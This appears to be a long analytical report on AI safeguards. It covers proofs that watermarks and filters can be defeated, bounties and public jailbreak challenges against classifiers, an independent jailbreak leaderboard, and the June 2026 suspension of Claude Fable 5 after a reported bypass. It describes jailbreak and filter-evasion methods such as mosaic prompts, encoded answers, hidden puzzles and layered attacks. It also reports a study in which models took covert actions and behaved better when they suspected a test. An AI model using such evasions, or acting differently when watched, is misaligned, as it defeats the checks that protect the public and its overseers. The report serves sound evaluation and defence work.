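Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the attack and tried it on three text watermarks, using passages of about 200 tokens. The average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after on a scale from −1, a strong preference for the original, to +1, and the averages were between −0.09 and −0.07. These averages cover only successful attacks and reflect a model's judgment instead of human readers'.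 The attack did not rely on a better writer, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text in all 40 comparisons with passages written entirely by the software that made the changes.

### Which assumptions a defender can reject

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing one, though they say they have no formal proof of this. The argument is plausible for a school essay but less so for a legal opinion, where someone who could spot a subtle mistake might not have needed the model. There are also proofs of the opposite conclusion for weaker attackers, showing that those who know too little about what good text looks like cannot remove certain watermarks without ruining the text.

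The second assumption is harder to check. It fails for a question with exactly one right answer, but then there is no room for a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the assumption to hold wherever watermarking is feasible. But a question can have many good answers that are too different to be connected by small changes. For example, a text halfway between two correct proofs of a theorem is usually not a proof. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also sets no limit on how many changes the attacker may need, so an attack that satisfies it could take too long to be practical.

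The experiment does not show that the second assumption holds, but in practice the attack needed much less than the theorem assumes. In one published example, an answer about why Tesla is worth so much money, three of the five headings were the same before and after the attack. The altered answer was clearly not a random draw from all good answers, yet the attack had removed the watermark.

A developer can also accept the theorem and claim only to offer a weak watermark. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are useful for keeping AI-generated text out of training data and for catching people who make little effort to avoid detection. They expect stronger models to help attackers more than defenders, but their proof does not establish this.

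### Proofs about filters

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call a general version of the split-question attack on the chemistry chatbot "mosaic prompts". The user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and then combines them. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that can each be harmless, so a filter that judges each answer by itself has no basis for blocking any of them. Letting the filter read whole conversations would not help, because no single conversation contains the plan.

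The user still has to know which parts to request and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model could supply every letter of a forbidden text without telling the user anything new. The danger therefore depends on whether the hard part of a task is making the pieces or assembling them.

They also give two formal results. The first applies Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly decide whether a program's behaviour has a particular property for every possible program. A filter therefore cannot be right about every program a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Virus scanners are useful even though they face the same obstacle.

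The second result concerns a user who asks the model to reply in a code. Any output could then be forbidden text in disguise, so a filter that must never let such text through has to block everything. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding and that the filter sees only the output, so it does not cover a filter that also reads the request. Although the proof rules out a perfect filter, a company could still have a useful one by blocking unintelligible replies and accepting that some of them will be harmless.

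A filter normally has to run faster and use less computation than the model it protects, or there would be little point in having both. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) build on this constraint in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, with a proof that uses time-lock puzzles. These puzzles are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on them. In one kind, the solver has to square a number t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n each time. Whoever made n by multiplying two primes can use those primes to take a shortcut.

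In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. If time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, no filter that is much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

The theorem shows only that there are models for which this works. The model in the proof is designed to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may seem contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before, and cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that stole more than $60 million. That is a good reason to be careful with a model from an untrusted supplier, who might have built in something similar. It is less of a concern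 for a company that filters its own model. Such a company can also use filters that read the model's activations, such as linear probes. The theorem does not cover these, because it applies only to filters without access to the model's internals.

A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It also relies on a special construction, in which an answer counts as harmful because of a puzzle hidden inside it. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe. Their proofs support this if "safe" means guaranteed safe whatever the model, but they do not show how well a particular filter protects a particular model.

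Instead of blocking suspicious prompts, a filter could reword every prompt to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues also prove that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewording, a hidden request can survive it too. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that enough rewriting removes any watermark, but it doesn't show that such a filter would work. Their attacker may replace one good essay with a different one, whereas a filter is useless if it changes the user's question.

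### Developers' decisions on text watermarks

By 2024 OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. The Decoder reported that the watermark was said to be 99.9 per cent effective with enough text, and that a survey commissioned by OpenAI found four-to-one support for AI detection. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, the company said it was being cautious because bad actors could easily get around the watermark and because it might stigmatise the use of AI as a writing aid by non-native English speakers. The first reason is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. The second would apply even to a watermark that nobody could remove. The Decoder also mentioned a worry that users would leave, so it is hard to say how much the technical weakness mattered.

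Google, by contrast, has used its SynthID watermark on text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Language models normally use a random number to choose between suitable words. SynthID instead calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding words, which leaves a pattern without favouring any word overall. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google tested the effect on quality by watermarking part of Gemini's live traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

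Google published SynthID's text method in 2024, after Zhang and colleagues had finished their experiments. Experiments on earlier watermarks could not have established a result for SynthID, but their theorem applies to it if the two assumptions hold, because the theorem covers any watermark with a random key and a low false positive rate.

Other developers followed when the law required it. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported shortly beforehand in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Brittney Ball, 2026), so the duty now applies to both old and new systems.

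Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID, and said openly that it was doing this to comply with the Act. It is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. The post is frank about the limits:

- Short texts, factual passages and computer code offer few free choices of words, so they carry little or no watermark.
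- A detection shows that Claude was probably involved, but cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.
- If the detector finds nothing, that does not show that a person wrote the text.
- Light editing will probably leave some of the watermark, but a complete rewrite will remove it.

Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. This is reasonable if a person replaces every word, but it is not a good answer to Zhang and colleagues, whose attack made all the changes with software. A post that month on the blog of CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, said that an outsider named Meyer had already shown that the watermark could be defeated.

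OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026 and turned it on by default only in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's test results. With a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. After a quarter of the words had changed, the detection rate fell to 17 per cent.

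A university that checked 5,000 honest essays at that false positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 of them. OpenAI cites the risk of such errors as a reason to restrict the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. The restriction protects students, but it also prevents most readers from checking whether a text is marked. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, made the 2022 proposal that led to this family of watermarks. He welcomed the law but told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, that the lack of effective public detection tools was disappointing.

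### Whether the proofs changed deployment

The proofs did not stop developers from using watermarks. Google introduced its text watermark the year after Zhang and colleagues published their proof, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed when the EU required it. OpenAI's earlier delay is the only one of these decisions that is consistent with the theorem, and the company had other reasons for it. The people who drafted the EU's code of practice on marking also knew that watermarks were fragile. A Substack post by mvidmar quotes the second draft: "No single active marking technique suffices". In that draft, they asked companies to combine watermarks with metadata and with logs or fingerprints of what their models produce.

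Companies' claims are closer to what the theorem allows. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer what Zhang and colleagues would call a weak watermark, and both say that editing can defeat it. The theorem may not be why they say this, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues had discussed paraphrasing and other attacks ten months before it appeared, and any company could discover the problem by rewording a few texts. But because of the theorem, a company that announces an unremovable watermark now has to say which of the two assumptions is false.

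The filter proofs are even harder to connect to particular decisions. Developers still build safety classifiers, and few claim that they are perfect; Anthropic has said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Glukhov and colleagues recommended controlling access and monitoring users instead of relying on a filter to recognise every harmful text. Security engineers were giving the same advice long before there were theorems about language models, so companies that follow it may not be responding to the proofs.

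## Bug bounties, public challenges and outside evaluators

No filter is perfect, so a company that relies on one needs to know how much time and skill it takes to bypass it. The obvious way to find out is to let people try. A live safeguard is harder to study than a published defence because the developer keeps the details secret, can change them quickly and may suspend the accounts of people who attack it. The value of a test therefore depends heavily on who arranges it.

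| | Developer-run bounty or challenge | Evaluator invited before release | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The developer, which also sets the questions and decides what counts as a break | The developer offers a model, and the two sides agree what to test | The tester |
| Access | A system that entrants may attack freely, often with feedback on their attempts | Unreleased models, and sometimes internal information | Whatever any customer can use |
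| Who publishes what | The developer, usually totals and broad kinds of attack; non-disclosure terms may bind the entrants | The developer, usually a summary; sometimes the evaluator also reports | The tester, usually leaving out working attacks |

Anthropic has tested several generations of one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, with the first two designs.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

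*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes safety classifiers that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows a model to explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers in every category. Software then translates, rewords and disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks. The classifiers train on all of this, plus harmless material that keeps false positives down. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

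The original design used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer while the model was writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic told the testers how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed.

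None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. They estimate from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low pay for skilled work.

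The prototype that withstood the bug bounty was too strict for commercial use, refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A later, more practical version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without classifiers and increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. By early 2025, however, that version had been tested only on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. It blocked over 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone.

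Many of the better reports exploited the marking scheme. Some testers reworded the questions until they were almost harmless, and others got very long answers that gained marks for their length. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let the model write up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged its answer. Real attackers could have used that error too, and testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed it.

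### The February 2025 challenge

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a more practical version. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic added the results to the post announcing the challenge, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work.

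For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. On the last two days four entrants did, one of them a team of two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that two had not. It called the fourth borderline, because the entrant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the attack to several questions. The successful methods included encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and planted instructions. Anthropic had offered prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, but paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

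The total of 339 includes only people who had already got past the first question, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The report estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. On most questions, the jailbroken answers were less detailed than those of an unguarded model. This is weak evidence that jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities because, as Anthropic points out, entrants moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score.

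The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Entrants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a poison might have to test the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them. But a determined criminal would have more than a week.

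By May 2025 Anthropic was using these results to argue that its safeguards were good enough for models that might help amateurs make such weapons. It acknowledged that its products used smaller classifiers than the tests did, tuned to produce fewer false positives, so they might be easier to beat. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

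A bounty cannot confirm a safety claim that depends on how soon Anthropic notices a jailbreak and repairs its classifier. Anthropic tested the repair by splitting about 16,000 attack prompts from the first bounty into an earlier and a later half. Retraining the classifier on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. It also raised the share of harmless questions blocked in one set of hard biology problems from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

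Anthropic now keeps a bounty open for universal jailbreaks of these classifiers, and in 2025 it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for each one. It calculates that a skilled tester who found one in about 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top reward, but nobody found one in the first bounty.

### What the next generation changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless text and had the model put it back together. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so that a classifier reading only the answer could not tell what it was about. Both methods made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack of this type reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent, and another reduced it to 49 per cent.

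Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that produced it. It took more compute to run, so the company put a less demanding check in front of it. In the final system, that check is a linear probe on the model's activations, the same simple tool that outperformed sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's comparison. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

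Paid testers attacked every version. Cunningham and colleagues counted a break as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Breaks that answered all eight questions | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
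| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version costs 3.5 per cent as much to run as the previous generation and refuses one ordinary request in 2,000. The improvement in security is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues say the final version was the most robust of the four systems in testing, but this rests on a single break in 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours. If it were only as secure as the two-stage version, and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 48 per cent chance of one break or none in that many attempts. If it were only as secure as the previous generation, the chance would be about 12 per cent. The results are also harder to compare because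 the systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

The zero in the paper's table means that no bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version. According to a footnote, however, expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore shows only what its entrants could do for the money on offer.

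### Evaluators invited before release

Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bug bounty and invited outside organisations to test the model. SecurityWeek reported that the bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreaks. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, without finding one. But Anthropic also said that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Within days of the launch, the alleged bypass that led the US government to shut off access had cast doubt on these assurances.

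UK AISI's record elsewhere suggests that it might have succeeded with more time. Xander Davies leads a team there that has spent two years looking for universal jailbreaks, working with most of the leading developers. According to the summary of his talk in *State of Jailbreaks*, the team had broken every system it tested. However, for some models, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

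That is a 42-fold increase, and the testers were presumably improving as well, so it is good evidence that safeguards can get better quickly, though not that all of them have. Davies found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, so a company that does not do that work should not expect a more capable model to resist jailbreaks better.

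The 7 hours and the 33 hours that the quickest winner of Anthropic's challenge needed are not directly comparable, because UK AISI's testers are specialists and the two tests used different questions and pass marks. A time series is most useful when the same people repeat the same test, which is possible for an institute with a standing invitation but not in a one-off challenge.

Developers can also act on invited evaluators' findings before releasing a product. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and judged its safeguards stronger than those of an earlier model, o3. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the non-profit says this work and one of its benchmarks prompted fixes at OpenAI and Google. However, the developer decides how long evaluators have and which version they test, and readers of a launch announcement seldom learn either.

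Developers sometimes invite outsiders to test a training method before they rely on it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI trained versions of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall rules against covert behaviour and reason about them before acting. The researchers then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation unlike those in training and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

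The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show to outsiders in full, often included remarks that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when a model believed it was being tested and more common when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests, in which case the rates in ordinary use would be higher than those measured.

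Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting a test because it worried that the model might behave differently when it had such suspicions. This worry mostly doesn't apply to jailbreak testing, because if a model gives a tester usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the safeguard has failed regardless of what the model suspected about the tester.

### Tests nobody asked for

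Independent testers choose their own targets but lack inside knowledge. One way around this is to build a copy. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues did this in *STACK*, a 2025 study by FAR.AI with researchers from UK AISI. They built an open-source imitation of the layered safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI use, with one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. Both classifiers were ordinary language models given a few examples of what to block. Together they reduced the success rate of existing attacks to zero on ClearHarm, a set of requests for help with catastrophic crimes.

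McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack that targets the layers one at a time and combines the results. It succeeded on 71 per cent of the same requests, although the attacker saw only the system's output. When the researchers prepared the attack without any access to the target, it still worked on 33 per cent.

This weakens a common argument for defence-in-depth. If each of two layers independently stops 90 per cent of attacks, only 1 per cent should get through both. That calculation doesn't hold if an attacker can work out which layer blocked the last attempt and concentrate on it, rather than having to beat both at once by luck. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the attempt. The study did not test the commercial systems, which are probably stronger than the copy, so its success rates do not apply to them.

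The think tank GovAI complained in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there was no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies, through the interfaces that ordinary customers use (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and hacking.

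Running every attack on every request would have been impractical, so the researchers tested in rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, which alone took 240,000 prompts. Attacks that worked on at least half of these moved on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half moved on to all 72. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests.

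| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5. Its developer had made some progress in biology, where ten of the expert's attacks had been universal on the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, or did worse.

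Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that nobody can reliably use known or easily discovered jailbreaks to get help with weapons or hacking from a model. To meet it, a developer need only use publicly described defences that its competitors already run, such as filters on requests and answers and monitors on a model's reasoning or activations. Passing does not mean that a model is secure. The argument for the standard is that a company that fails it has no technical excuse, and the ranking supports this because two companies had already passed.

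Timm and colleagues list several limitations. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they consider especially effective against the best-defended models. They checked whether an answer was relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether it was correct. Their cost figures assume an attacker who already has their software. Experts also disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were.

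Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the automated judge missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks and counted 2.3 per cent of failed ones as successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a count of zero is slightly weaker evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

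More seriously, the leaderboard does not report how often each model refuses harmless requests, so a system that blocked every mention of chemistry would top the ranking. When the researchers sent the harmful requests to Fable 5 with no jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused almost all of them, but in chemistry and explosives the refusals usually came from the model itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on a later version, Fable 5.1, that its classifiers still block some harmless uses, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

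The winners, Anthropic and OpenAI, may also have had an advantage because FAR.AI had previously attacked their safeguards for them, which gave them a chance to fix weaknesses its testers knew how to find. A test by evaluators who hadn't worked with any of the companies might show a smaller gap. The earlier testing doesn't make the ranking unfair to Google and SpaceXAI, though, because anyone can look up most of the techniques.

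The press statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful than the technical report. It says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The statement also says that the four models faced identical conditions, but the researchers set different limits on the length of their answers and ran the first round on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting than the others. A lower setting generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so it is unlikely to have helped the two winners.

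FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted version before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their defences. The public version omits the working attacks, but governments, developers and established security researchers can apply for the omitted material.

A week after the Fable 5 launch, however, another independent tester, Franco (2026), concluded in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* that even the most heavily tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This need not contradict the leaderboard, which used a fixed list of attacks and did not search for new ones.

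### What finding nothing shows

Suppose a tester draws attacks at random from a large pool, tries n of them and none works. If each has the same chance p of working, and one attempt does not affect another, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, p could still be as high as 0.3 per cent.

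If n attempts all fail, the probability p that an attempt succeeds is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3/n. An attacker would then need 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, which is at least about n/3. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a success is at least about nc/3, a third of what the tester spent. A tester who spends $30,000 and finds nothing can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that a break by the same method would cost at least about $10,000 on average.

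The formula applies to independent attempts, but entrants in Anthropic's public challenge learned as they went, so it would have overestimated the effort they needed. If they spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had worked for about 2,640 hours by the end of the fifth day, and none had answered all eight questions. The formula would then have given an expected effort of at least 880 hours per success. Four entrants succeeded over the next two days, or one for every 264 hours of work. For the 1,000 hours of bounty testing on Fable 5, the formula would give at least 333 hours per universal jailbreak, which could be too high for the same reason.

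FAR.AI's method suits the rule better because software drew the 1,000 attacks at random, and the leaderboard's bound of $14,200 uses this rule. To calculate the cost, the researchers multiply the price of a request by the average number of requests per attack and by the number of attacks, then divide by the number of successes. When there are no successes, they divide by −ln 0.05, or about 3.

However, the published figures do not seem to follow from that formula. The price of a request depends on the company's charges and the length of the answer, so the bound should vary between models. The report instead gives exactly $14,200 wherever the researchers found nothing, including for biology on Grok and Gemini, and does not explain why.

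The bound should also depend on the attacker's strategy. The report considers a careful attacker, who screens each attack on eight requests and fully tests only the promising ones, and a careless attacker, who tests every attack on all 103 requests. It gives both the same bound, although the careless attacker should use about 13 times as many requests when almost nothing passes the screening.

The published bound of $14,200, based on 1,000 failures, implies a cost of about $43 per attack. That would be 41 cents per request for the careless attacker, which is plausible, or more than $5 per request for the careful one, which is hard to believe. FAR.AI's own random search cost about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, or $4 to $5 per attack across all five domains. The published bound therefore probably applies to the careless attacker, and the bound for the careful one would be nearer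 $1,100.

This affects the headline claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold. The report estimates what the careful attacker would pay for a first universal jailbreak in each domain where one was found: $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. A lower bound of $1,100 would leave the ranking unchanged, but the test would then have demonstrated a gap of about elevenfold at most. The true gap could be much larger, since no finite number of failures can set an upper limit on the cost.

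These bounds don't apply to the 500 attacks the expert chose, because those attacks were not a random sample. Their failure against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative because they were so effective against the other two models, but it can't be used to calculate a price.

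## Case histories of developers responding to a published weakness

Developers seldom explain in detail why they changed a safeguard, so outsiders have to infer whether a reported weakness prompted the change. They can rule this out if the developer made the change before it received the private report, which may be months before publication. A change soon after the report is only weak evidence of influence, because large developers adjust their safeguards all the time.

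The developer's stated reason for a change is also evidence, but a company may overstate a report's influence to look responsive, or understate it because admitting that the report was serious could help someone who later sues. How closely the change fits the finding is usually more informative. If researchers report that a filter misses requests written in Welsh and the company retrains it on Welsh, the report is the obvious explanation. A general plan to improve its filters would be weaker evidence, because the company might have announced it anyway.

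Other pressures, such as a new law, a rival's launch or a planned sale of shares, may also have influenced a developer's response. For example, OpenAI had both a technical and a commercial reason to hold back its text watermark, and nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It deliberately set Fable 5's safety classifiers to block many harmless requests, to leave a wide margin around the harmful ones.

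Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found a way to get information that could help with a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

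A source at Anthropic told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. A letter from the Commerce Department, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get permission before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

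Officials said that Anthropic had refused to cooperate that day. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by repairing the flaw or pausing access. Officials also believed that no other model on the market matched Mythos's abilities, which would make a gap in Fable's safeguards more serious than the same gap in a weaker model's.

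The government may have had other motives. Earlier in the year it had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic's expansion of access to Mythos had damaged trust. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the bypass, though it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some AI exports may need restricting, questioned whether national security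 was the real reason.

An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Reporters could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, though one source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the models went offline, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem to harm Anthropic. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic result.

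### What the Amazon report showed

The report was private, and most people who argued about it that week had not read it. Anthropic sent a copy to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. Moussouris founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She gave her opinion in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

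According to Moussouris, the researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for security problems. The model refused, but it repaired the code when they asked it to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris does not consider this a jailbreak. People who defend software need to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and in her view the researchers had asked for exactly that. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out, however, that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could make the same request to learn where the flaws are.

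Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, inexpensive models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

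The tests show only that the easy examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. To learn whether the same request would have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, someone would have to try it on harder code. Anthropic's account describes no such test.

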